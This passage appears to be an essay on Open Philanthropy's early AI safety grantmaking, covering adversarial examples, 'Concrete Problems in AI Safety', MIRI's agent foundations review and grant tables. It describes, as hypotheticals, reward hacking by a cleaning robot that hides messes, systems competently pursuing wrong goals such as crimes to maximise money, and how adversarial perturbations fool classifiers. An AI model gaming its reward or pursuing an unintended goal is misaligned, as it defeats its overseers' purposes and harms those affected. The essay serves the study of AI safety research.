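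The attacker's change therefore has about 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size. It would lower an image's score from 1 to −0.93 and change its class, while random noise would almost never move the score that far. The attacker needs only a little over four of the eight steps to bring the score to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalised this calculation: the score moves by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. They thought deep networks were vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way, and used this idea to design a fast attack. One of their digit-recognition networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training on images with random noise hardly helped, leaving the error at 86% to 90%, but training on attacked images cut it to 17.9%. This fits the arithmetic,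 because random noise seldom comes close to the worst case.

Researchers still disagree about whether linearity explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions the fast attack uses. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found some support for the linear explanation but reviewed several rivals, including the idea that networks rely on patterns in the data that help to tell classes apart but that small changes easily disrupt. The worked example therefore proves only that small changes can add up, which is enough to show why a low average error offers little protection against an attacker.

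### From a mislabelled panda to catastrophe

In his 2017 talk, Dewey illustrated misalignment with a picture of a panda altered to fool a neural network. The network's designers wanted it to classify images as people would, but it was easy to find a case where it did something no person would. Dewey liked the example because it was simple, but he warned that this kind of fragility was "not a full picture" of misalignment.

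Misclassifying a picture of a panda harms nobody, but part of Open Philanthropy's argument concerned systems with the same weakness making important decisions in unfamiliar conditions. It argued that more capable systems would probably face larger differences between their training data and the conditions they were used in, because people would use them in more places and because using them might itself change the world. Developers cannot collect training examples in advance from a world changed by transformative AI.

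Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a system that runs a power grid. It wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of electricity, sends more and overloads the grid. They also worried about safety checks that depend on machine learning. If a robot uses one trained model to act and another to confirm that its route is clear, unfamiliar surroundings could make both models fail.

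Ordinary testing gives limited reassurance when a single error could be catastrophic. If a system makes a million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million failure-free trials in conditions that match real use. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy's list of reliability topics included verification. A mathematical proof can cover every input of a certain kind, but only for properties that someone has defined precisely.

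The other part of the argument concerned a system's goals. In reward learning, a system might learn from people a function that scores possible outcomes, then look for actions whose outcomes score highly. Like any learned model, the function will contain mistakes. A system that searches hard for high scores is likely to find them, much as an attacker would, even though nobody intends harm.

A learned function might correctly score all but ten of a million possible plans, but give those ten harmful plans extremely high scores. Because it is wrong about only one plan in 100,000, a plan chosen at random would almost certainly be safe. But a system that compared all million plans and picked the highest-scoring one would choose a harmful plan every time. The average error is almost no guide to this danger, which grows as systems become more capable because they can search more plans.

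In 2016, *Concrete Problems* linked adversarial examples to learned rewards. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) described adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. The fellowship description later said that reliability failures could be especially harmful if they led a system to learn its objective incorrectly.

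For a foundation worried about accidents, this is a better reason to fund research on adversarial examples than the threat of hackers, because it applies even if there are no attackers. But it was an argument by analogy. Nobody had shown in 2016 that a method for protecting image classifiers from tiny changes would also protect a learned reward from a powerful search, which could make larger changes. Amodei and colleagues expected resistance to adversarial examples to address only some of the ways a system could exploit its reward. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess can close its eyes, even if its vision works perfectly.

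### The five problems of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The imaginary office-cleaning robot comes from *Concrete Problems*, in which Amodei and colleagues used it to explain all five of their research problems.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out other things people care about | Knocks over a vase because that is the faster route |
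| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose | Covers up messes so that it cannot see them |
| Scalable oversight | People can check only a little of the system's work | Has to tell lost phones from rubbish without asking about every object |
| Safe exploration | The system does serious harm while trying things out | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The system's surroundings differ from those in training | Uses harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

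"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five research problems. Two of them, safe exploration and distributional shift, fall under reliability as the fellowship description later defined it. Two others, side effects and reward hacking, come from giving a system the wrong objective. The fifth, scalable oversight, arises when the objective may be right but takes too much time or money to check often. Karnofsky recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund, so its interests in 2016 were clearly wider than reliability.

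The paper made the risks look tractable because Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that a student could start at once and that would produce measurable results:

- Ask a simulated robot to move a block through a room full of vases, rearrange the vases each time, and see whether it learns to avoid them without instructions to do so.
- Let a system see its reward in only 10% of its practice attempts at a simple balancing task, and compare its learning speed with that of a system that always sees it.
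- Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings so that it judges its own uncertainty accurately on noisy or accented speech, without doing worse on the original recordings.

The experiments would be useful whether or not transformative AI ever arrived. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios such as superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They also expected the problems to become more important as systems grew more autonomous and worked in more complicated environments.

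"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed existing research in a way that may have made reliability look especially attractive. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had large literatures, while researchers had done much less on side effects and reward hacking. A funder looking for tractable problems would tend to prefer the first two, which had established methods, but one looking for neglected problems would tend to prefer the others. Open Philanthropy wanted problems that were both tractable and neglected, and the paper showed that these qualities could conflict.

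*Concrete Problems* influenced another funder, the Future of Life Institute, whose *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (December 2017) drew many of its suggestions from the paper and from MIRI's mathematical agenda. Open Philanthropy had ties to the paper beyond the four advisers among its authors. Amodei and colleagues thanked Karnofsky, Dewey and Beckstead for helpful discussions, and Christiano was supported by the 2015 grant round that the foundation helped fund.

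### A reliable system with the wrong goal

A system can cope well with a new situation and still do the wrong thing. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) called such failures "competent errors" and gave the example of a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. A more capable system with the wrong goal could do far more damage than one that broke down.

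More reliability could even make matters worse. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a system whose goal is to maximise the money in a bank account, which could lead it to commit crimes. Making that system work equally well in every country and under every kind of attack would also make it more reliable at committing those crimes.

The adversarial training formula includes y, the correct answer, so whoever trains the system must already know it. This is easy for a photograph of a panda, because everyone agrees that it is still a panda after a tiny change. It is much harder for a complicated plan whose consequences people cannot judge, and adversarial training does not help them find the answer.

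The foundation's definition of reliability also covers wrong goals, since a system that pursues the wrong goal in a new situation does not "perform as desired". This makes reliability a much bigger subject than the one most robustness researchers were studying. An image classifier has no plans of its own, so a better score on an image benchmark is little evidence that a more general system will keep the right goal. The foundation evidently saw this gap at some point, because its fellowship description directed applicants to a 2019 paper on learned optimisation, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, perhaps one its designers did not choose.

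Some reliability research would help address wrong goals more directly. A system that accurately estimated its own uncertainty could stop and ask when it was unsure what people wanted, though a system that was confident in a mistaken goal would not ask.

Reliability and reward learning therefore depend on each other. Reward learning is meant to supply the right target, and reliability to keep that target from failing when a powerful system searches for high scores. Reliability research alone would have been a weak programme for preventing catastrophe, but Dewey presented it as one of two priorities.

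### Tiny changes and real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who had helped to invent the fast attack, criticised the research on adversarial examples from inside the field. They found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random example, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker had to make a change nobody could notice.

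A common example in the papers was an attacker who alters a stop sign very slightly to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway. Making a model resist invisible changes might well be a bad trade if it then misreads more ordinary signs.

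Real attackers have more freedom than the rules allow. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind. A malware author can write a new program from scratch, as long as it still works. The usual measures, which compare pictures pixel by pixel, are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it counts as a large change under these measures.

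These criticisms applied to work that claimed to improve security, and Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there could be other reasons to study small changes. Open Philanthropy's reason was that it thought adversarial examples revealed a mismatch between the concepts a system had learned and the ones people wanted it to learn. A change can reveal this mismatch even if no real attacker would make it, and a tiny change is useful because it leaves no doubt about the right answer.

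The criticism of the measurements is harder for the foundation to answer. Researchers usually measured robustness by attacking a model and counting its mistakes. A weak attack made a model look safer than it was. Gilmer and colleagues reported that later work had found 18 proposed defences less robust than first claimed. Some papers even reported that a model did better against a stronger attacker, which should be impossible because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one.

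This kind of research had been attractive partly because its progress could be measured, but here the measurements were often wrong. The proof-based defence by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang avoided this problem, because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried, but the proof still held only if the attacker made small changes.

### Would industry have solved it anyway?

Companies lose customers when their products fail, so they have a strong reason to work on reliability even without philanthropic funding. This supports the view of the researchers Dewey met who expected to solve alignment along the way. More reliable systems are also easier to sell, so a grant for reliability research could slightly speed up the spread of the technology that worried the foundation.

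Adversarial examples were already a popular subject, even in academia. Dewey called them a "really hot topic", and Gilmer and colleagues wrote of a "torrent" of papers. Because the foundation favoured neglected work, one more paper on small changes to images was probably worth little by its standards. The case for such a grant had to depend on directing the work towards less popular questions, or on what the researchers would do later.

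Hendrycks and colleagues argued that commercial incentives would not be enough. Companies make their systems partly robust but have less reason to prepare for rare events outside past experience, and competition can lead them to neglect safety. They cited Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. They added that engineers make most of the decisions affecting a system's safety early in its development, so research that begins after an accident may come too late.

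The Boeing case shows that a large company can neglect safety even when failure is extremely expensive. But aircraft became very safe over the decades under commercial pressure and regulation, largely because investigators could learn from crashes. The argument for philanthropy is strongest for failures that are too rare or too large to learn from in this way, and those are the failures the foundation cared about most. The argument is much weaker for ordinary mistakes by image classifiers.

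Almost a decade after the first grants, industry's work had not made reliability research unnecessary. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) called research on reliability and security urgently needed. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, says existing alignment methods improve a system's behaviour in familiar conditions but often fail in novel or adversarial ones. Companies do work on the problem. For example, OpenAI's safety researchers supervise newcomers in adversarial robustness, among other areas, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*.

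Open Philanthropy also kept funding this kind of research in a different form. Its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* included adversarial machine learning, now mainly for large language models. In this work, one team tries to make a system follow a safety rule very reliably, and another looks for cases in which it breaks the rule. This is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues wanted, because the attackers are not limited to making slight changes to a random example.

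The problem's persistence is evidence against the prediction that industry would quickly solve it, but it does not show that the early academic grants helped. If methods for protecting image classifiers had carried over easily to language models, one might have expected more progress by now.

### Robustness as a way into the field

Robustness research could also draw people into AI safety, as Hendrycks argued in a comment on *Unsolved Problems* for the Alignment Newsletter. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and thought that research agendas concerned only with artificial general intelligence would never attract that many. He proposed to recruit people with interesting problems and professional prestige instead of philosophical arguments, and criticised those in the alignment community who looked down on researchers working on adversarial examples.

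He and his co-authors had followed this advice in the paper itself. They avoided the term "AGI" and mostly left existential risk implicit to avoid putting readers off. He discussed the connection to existential risk more openly in the newsletter. He argued that a system pursuing an imperfect stand-in for human values will look for flaws in the stand-in, which therefore has to be adversarially robust. He also pointed out that researchers still had no reliable classifier for unusual handwritten digits, although they had long been able to classify ordinary ones.

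Hendrycks was one of the foundation's fellows, and its adviser Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, so his argument is not independent support for the foundation's strategy. But it addresses a real difficulty: a field that accepts only people who already fear catastrophe will stay small and lose many of those best able to solve its technical problems.

The same strategy can also fill a field with people who never reach the harder questions. If researchers join because robustness benchmarks are interesting and prestigious, they have good reason to keep working on them. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to prevent this by urging researchers to study attacks that people can see, attacks that designers have not anticipated, and once-in-a-century events. Changing the benchmarks may be more effective than asking researchers to change their motives, but someone still has to check that the new benchmarks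 resemble the real dangers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also defined alignment more narrowly than the foundation did. They listed robustness and alignment as separate problems, and limited alignment to building models that represent human values and optimise them safely. The fellowship description included reliability in alignment. A grant for research on adversarial examples could therefore count as alignment research for the foundation but not for Hendrycks, even if they agreed about what the researcher was going to do.

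## Was robustness chosen over alignment research?

Open Philanthropy counted reliability research as part of alignment, so by its own definitions it could not have chosen one over the other. But its grants should show whether it preferred research on making AI systems reliable to research on giving them the right goals.

### What the university grants were for

The table sorts the foundation's main technical grants to universities between 2016 and 2020 by the topics the researchers planned to study. It leaves out the PhD fellowships, which students could use for any topic in AI.

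| Planned topic | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and objectives | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 |
| Values and objectives | The same center, for students and recent PhDs | November 2019 | $200,000 |
| Values and objectives | Levine and Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | $1,450,016 |
| Reliability and values | Liang, Stanford (both grants) | March and May 2017 | $1,362,600 |
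| Reliability and values | Steinhardt, Berkeley | December 2019 | $1,111,000 |
| Reliability and interpretability | Abbeel and Tamar, Berkeley | November 2018 | $1,145,000 |
| Reliability | Boneh and Tramer, Stanford | 2018 | $100,000 |
| Open | Bengio, Pineau and Precup, Montreal | July 2017 | $2,400,000 |
| Open | Maddison, Toronto | December 2020 | $520,000 |

Karnofsky counted the Montreal grant in his review of 2016, although its grant page gives the date as July 2017. Excluding it from the 2017 total lowers the faculty grants' share of that year's AI risk funding from 13% to about 7%.

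The grant to Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar comes closest to the usual description of the programme. They planned to use generative models, which learn what typical data look like well enough to produce new examples. In principle, such a model could help another system detect inputs unlike its training data. Open Philanthropy expected students to apply the idea to classifiers, systems that imitate people and reinforcement learning. But the grant was for interpretability as well as robustness, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* gives its purpose as "interpretable decision making with generative models".

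Steinhardt's students at Berkeley were to work on robustness, value learning and "aggregating preferences" (combining what different people want), according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The last two topics are about goals.

The smallest grant funded research on machine learning security, which studies how badly a model can behave when someone attacks it. Open Philanthropy thought excellent work on this would be very important for AI safety, and it considered Dan Boneh's student Florian Tramer very strong. It called the grant a "small nudge" to the field.

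Grants for work on values and objectives totaled about $7.2 million, or 52% of the $13.8 million in the table. Grants mainly for reliability totaled $1.2 million, or 9%. Even if Liang, Steinhardt, Maddison and the Montreal professors had spent all their grant money on reliability, its share would have been 48%.

Russell's center received most of the money for work on values and objectives. Of the money that went to other recipients, about 18% was for values and objectives, 15% was for reliability, and two-thirds went to researchers with mixed or open agendas. So the smaller grants show no clear preference for either topic.

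Open Philanthropy also funded some robustness work as part of its AI governance grantmaking. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* mentions the foundation's funding for two 2020 reports, one by Lohn and one by Flournoy and colleagues, on the robustness and testing of machine learning systems.

The usual description fits the grants made just after 2020 better. The foundation gave $330,000 each to David Wagner at Berkeley and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon to work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". In January 2021 it gave another $150,000 for a study of attacks on machine learning, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research*. Anyone who knew the programme mainly through these grants could easily think robustness had always been its focus.

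Dewey's 2017 talk does not suggest a preference for robustness either. Reward learning was one of his two priorities and the subject of the project he praised most warmly. In that project, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people rate a system's behaviour and used the ratings to guide its training.

### The money that went elsewhere

The $30 million for OpenAI was more than twice the total for universities in the table. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, in which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, helped oversee its safety work and planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue there for alignment research, among other things, to the extent that there was promising work to do.

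The foundation explained the size of its grant to OpenAI partly by saying it was very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. It thought working closely with OpenAI was much more likely to have the impact it wanted than supporting any particular line of research. It added that much of its other AI work also prioritized building a field over any line of research. This is good evidence that the university grants were not a judgment about which topic mattered most.

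The same page says the foundation hoped such partnerships would raise the "general profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. So legitimacy was a stated aim of its largest AI grant, though the foundation did not use the word when it funded Russell's center.

MIRI, which worked mainly on agent foundations, received about $14.6 million in four general grants, slightly more than the university grants in the table combined, though counting the fellowships would put academia ahead by about $5 million. The foundation also gave $1,593,333 in 2020 to Ought, an organisation studying how to break difficult thinking into small tasks that people or machines can do separately. According to Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, the foundation considered this research relevant to alignment.

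This spending makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy had turned away from alignment research. But it did openly doubt agent foundations research, and its reasons show what it was actually choosing between.

### What agent foundations was trying to do

MIRI's researchers thought that nobody could say exactly how an AI system ought to reason, even if it had unlimited computing power. They wanted to work that out before anyone built a very capable system. They called the central part of the programme highly reliable agent design. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, listed several of its topics:

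- **Learning from inside the world.** Existing theories treat an agent as separate from the world it studies, but a real AI system runs on a computer that is part of that world.
- **Decision theory.** An agent may have to choose when others can predict its choice, or when copies of it face the same one.
- **Logical uncertainty.** Some facts follow from what an agent already knows but take too long to work out. Someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of pi might give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, although the answer is already fixed.
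- **Vingean reflection.** A system may need to trust a more powerful system, such as its own successor, without being able to simulate it.

The closest thing to an existing answer was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. It predicts the future using a version of Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the agent's observations so far. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. No real computer can fully carry this out. MIRI wanted a better ideal than AIXI and, if possible, a proof that it was the only acceptable one.

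All of this work concerns how an agent should reason, whatever its goals are, so it is not reward learning. It is also not robustness research in the sense of making a trained network resist altered images.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to evaluate, so it organised a review of five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about systems that reason about computations like their own. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute. Choosing newer work also helped avoid papers that Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have worked on.

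Two of the four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. The foundation also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. The fifth result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the programme could make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

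Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research programme had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research the foundation might support. Reviewers mostly found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one admired a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

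The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation thought its money mattered most in that scenario.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the review was weak evidence about MIRI's progress. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 90% of the time if MIRI had made little progress and 80% of the time if it had made substantial progress. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance of substantial progress should then lower that only to 47% after an unimpressed review. The foundation knew of the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to a review.

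Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It made the grant partly because its own assessment of the research might be wrong, and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also had reasons that had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about value alignment in depth since 2001, it brought more technical people into the subject, and its staff had given a lot of time to the review.

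The foundation also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. This was a serious drawback for a funder trying to win acceptance within machine learning, even if MIRI's mathematics was right.

### How Dewey arrived at 10%

In his 2017 essay Dewey tried to set out the best case for highly reliable agent design that he could find:

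1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers should therefore understand reasoning and decision-making deeply before they build such a system.

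Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that theories like AIXI were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that MIRI's approach would produce a description anyone could apply to a real system. He knew of no case where researchers had used a complete set of axioms to find or fix a problem in an AI system. Relating such axioms to modern machine learning seemed extremely difficult to him, and approximating them for practical use might destroy the properties that made them attractive.

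He also thought a very promising programme would have won more supporters among AI researchers. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia could explain the lack of interest. He thought something similar had happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's decision theory, though he believed it was a significant advance. But he doubted style was the main problem here, because AI researchers had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, including how to specify human values.

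Because of these two doubts, he put the chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help researchers build aligned systems at 20%, if people did little other alignment research. He lowered it to 10% because he expected other research to make MIRI's less necessary.

He suggested an alternative, "learning to reason from humans", which drew heavily on Christiano's ideas. It meant training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system would not need a perfect model of human judgement, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to tell that they don't want to be killed.

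Dewey wanted such systems to recognise unfamiliar situations, detect uncertainty about whether people would approve, and then act cautiously or ask, which requires reliability. He was choosing between two approaches to alignment, one that combined reliability with learning from people and another called agent foundations.

His percentages were rough judgements, and he expected parts of the essay to prove mistaken. He was about 75% confident in his claim that other research was more promising. Multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% would give 5%, but his final figure was 10%, so he was evidently not using a simple formula. He said that MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had a good record on AI risk, and that their confidence raised the lowest credence he was willing to hold.

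A 10% chance of being very useful can justify a lot of money under hits-based giving. Dewey wanted to support enough agent foundations research to find out whether he was wrong about it, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. He expected most of the value of the foundation's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. Agent foundations was much less useful for this because few AI researchers supported it.

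### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied in the comments on Dewey's essay. He thought the essay was a decent summary but disagreed with its claim that minor mistakes would probably be catastrophic. He expected that a seriously flawed system would most often not work. He also thought it likely that the developers would see that the system was misaligned but not know how to fix it in a reasonable time.

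Soares was more worried about early choices that look harmless. In the 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start, and decades later this was still a major source of security flaws. He thought that designers who lacked a basic theory of reasoning would make similar choices by guesswork and would struggle to add the missing understanding late in development.

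He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. The work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes offered better examples. It shows that basic theory can be extremely useful. But many elegant theories have never helped an engineer, and Soares could not show in advance whether MIRI's would.

Another commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. For instance, Solomonoff induction has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. If he was right, some reliability research could help both programmes.

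### Why support for MIRI grew anyway

Dewey published his essay by early July 2017. In October the foundation gave MIRI more than seven times as much as it had the year before.

| Date | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50 million |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |
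| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million |

Open Philanthropy explained that a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The reviewer had an outstanding reputation in machine learning and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

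Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had funded several other groups. The new grant averaged $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million it had refused to give in 2016.

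One good review is weak evidence that the research will probably work, but the change makes more sense if the foundation needed only a credible chance of a very large success. The decision also fits Dewey's essay, in which he treated the lack of respected supporters as a major reason for doubt.

The later increases are weaker evidence of what the technical staff thought. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains that the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount, while the foundation saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant.

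The committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers. Each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and the foundation averaged the proposals, according to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*. The foundation introduced this method because it had struggled to judge how large the grants should be, and it chose averages over majority votes to leave room for individual judgement. Averaging can give a few enthusiastic members a lot of influence. If four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give $11 million, the average is $3 million, three times what most of them wanted.

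By 2020 the foundation was MIRI's main funder. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget. Some of this money did not come from the foundation's usual backers. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists Good Ventures' share of the new grant as $6,243,750.

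### When the other option becomes the better gift

After the 2016 review, a donor decided to give to MIRI for the first time. The donor broadly shared the foundation's doubts about MIRI's research, but the comparison with an unsupervised student seemed unfair to them because stating a new problem precisely can be harder than solving it.

The donor had once thought it more urgent to build a field that mainstream AI researchers would join. By late 2016 that work was growing quickly and needed people more than money, while MIRI had just missed its fundraising target. The donor guessed that this favoured giving to MIRI over other technical safety work by a factor of perhaps 5 to 20.

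This is a good argument about where the next dollar should go. Someone can think university research is more valuable overall and still give to MIRI, if the universities cannot use much more money. But the argument works only once somebody else is paying for the field, so it does not suggest that the foundation was wrong to start with professors. It also depends on how large the gap in quality is. If another dollar of university research would do 30 times as much good, even a factor of 20 would not be enough.

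Dewey had also noticed that MIRI could expand with more money alone, whereas other technical grants took up a lot of his colleagues' time. That gave MIRI an advantage with a foundation that had plenty of money and few staff, and it may help explain why a programme that preferred other research spent so much on MIRI.

### Why fund robustness at all?

The foundation's reasons for preferring reliability to agent foundations are better documented than its reasons for preferring reliability to reward learning. In the table below, "stated" means that the foundation, its staff or its advisers gave the reason. "Inferred" means that none of them gave the reason but it fits the record, and "unsupported" means that there are no good grounds for it in the record. The last column can explain only individual grants, because the grants show no overall preference for reliability over reward learning.

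| Possible reason | Over agent foundations | Over reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Useful if deep learning leads to transformative AI | Stated | Unsupported |
| Easier to make progress on | Stated by some advisers | Inferred |
| Professors were willing to study it | Stated | Inferred |
| Advisers had machine learning backgrounds | Inferred | Unsupported |

The reason based on deep learning has the strongest support. In its later description of the fellowship, Open Philanthropy explained that it chose research topics by imagining that people would build very powerful systems with the most common methods of the day, then asking how those methods could fail to produce aligned systems. This approach leads to research on reliability, but it leads just as directly to research on reward learning, because a system built with deep learning also needs a goal.

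Tractability probably mattered too. Some of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work thought that solving its problems could be beneficial but that progress would be difficult. Reliability also had a larger literature, which would have made it easier for a newcomer to start. But the foundation did not give this as a reason for choosing reliability over reward learning.

The foundation did not have to settle for robustness to get professors interested, because Russell, Levine and Dragan were willing to study objectives. Professors' willingness is still an attractive explanation for the robustness funding, since adversarial examples were fashionable and Dewey did care about what researchers would take up. It was one of his reasons for preferring other work to MIRI's. But he also wrote that research directions had to be among the most promising available if they were to build the field well, and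 he rejected the idea of funding unpromising research just because it was attractive.

A commenter on Dewey's essay pointed out that all four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. The commenter saw no sign that the foundation had asked comparably critical advisers, such as researchers in MIRI's tradition, about the grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. Another participant agreed that the published case for the OpenAI grant reflected poorly on the foundation, but doubted that adding such researchers would solve the problem. Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and this participant could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better.

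A shared background could have made the advisers too pessimistic about agent foundations. But it is a poor explanation for preferring robustness to reward learning, since Christiano's own ideas were about learning from people. Dewey considered the advisers among the best-qualified outsiders to judge MIRI, and their assessment was probably his most important evidence that the field's lack of interest was due to the research itself. If all four were too pessimistic for the same reason, his 10% was too low.

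## How the foundation's own tests and later decisions bear on the case

Open Philanthropy attached a numerical forecast to the Berkeley grant and reviewed its AI grants internally. Either could have shown whether its judgement was good. Its later decisions about whether to fund the same professors again, and on what terms to fund new ones, give some idea of how its thinking changed.

### The Berkeley forecast

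When it funded Russell's center in August 2016, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one technical adviser. Staff wanted to write down the predictions behind a grant so they could check later how accurate those predictions were.

The foundation does not seem to have published whether the Center was spending $2 million a year by August 2018. It gave the Center more money in 2019, and Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed continued support for the Center among the year's AI highlights. Staff probably still thought well of the Center, but that doesn't show whether it reached that level of spending.

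The spending target was modest, since Russell thought the Center could reach it in its first year if fully funded. But the foundation's grant would cover only a little over half the target, so the Center would need roughly $900,000 a year from other funders unless it spent the grant early. The forecast therefore depended largely on whether Russell could raise money.

Even a published result would have revealed little about the foundation's judgement. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Staff could find out whether they were well calibrated only by making many 50% forecasts and checking whether about half came true.

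The forecast also left out the main reason for having a center, which was to bring new researchers into the field and keep them there. A better test would have been to predict how many of the Center's students would still be working on AI risk five years later.

### Reviews that stayed internal

By early 2018 the foundation had completed an internal "portfolio review" of its AI grants, covering their impact, the lessons learned and what to expect from them. Karnofsky wrote that the foundation might later publish summaries of such reviews. A year later he named only the criminal justice and farm animal teams as having produced reviews, and said the foundation had not yet published summaries of those. The foundation seems never to have published a summary of the AI review.

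The review could not have contained much about the professors' results, because Liang's main grant was less than a year old and Levine and Dragan's was only a few months old. It might still have included what staff had learned from negotiating the grants, which would be useful to know.

In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky explained why the foundation had published so little. It had finished one major case study of its impact and was working on several smaller ones, but many of them drew on frank conversations with grantees and others, which made them unsuitable for publication. This is a fair reason to keep individual conversations private, because a professor would not criticize a colleague if they expected the criticism to be published. It is a weaker reason for publishing nothing about a whole group of grants, since a summary need not identify anyone.

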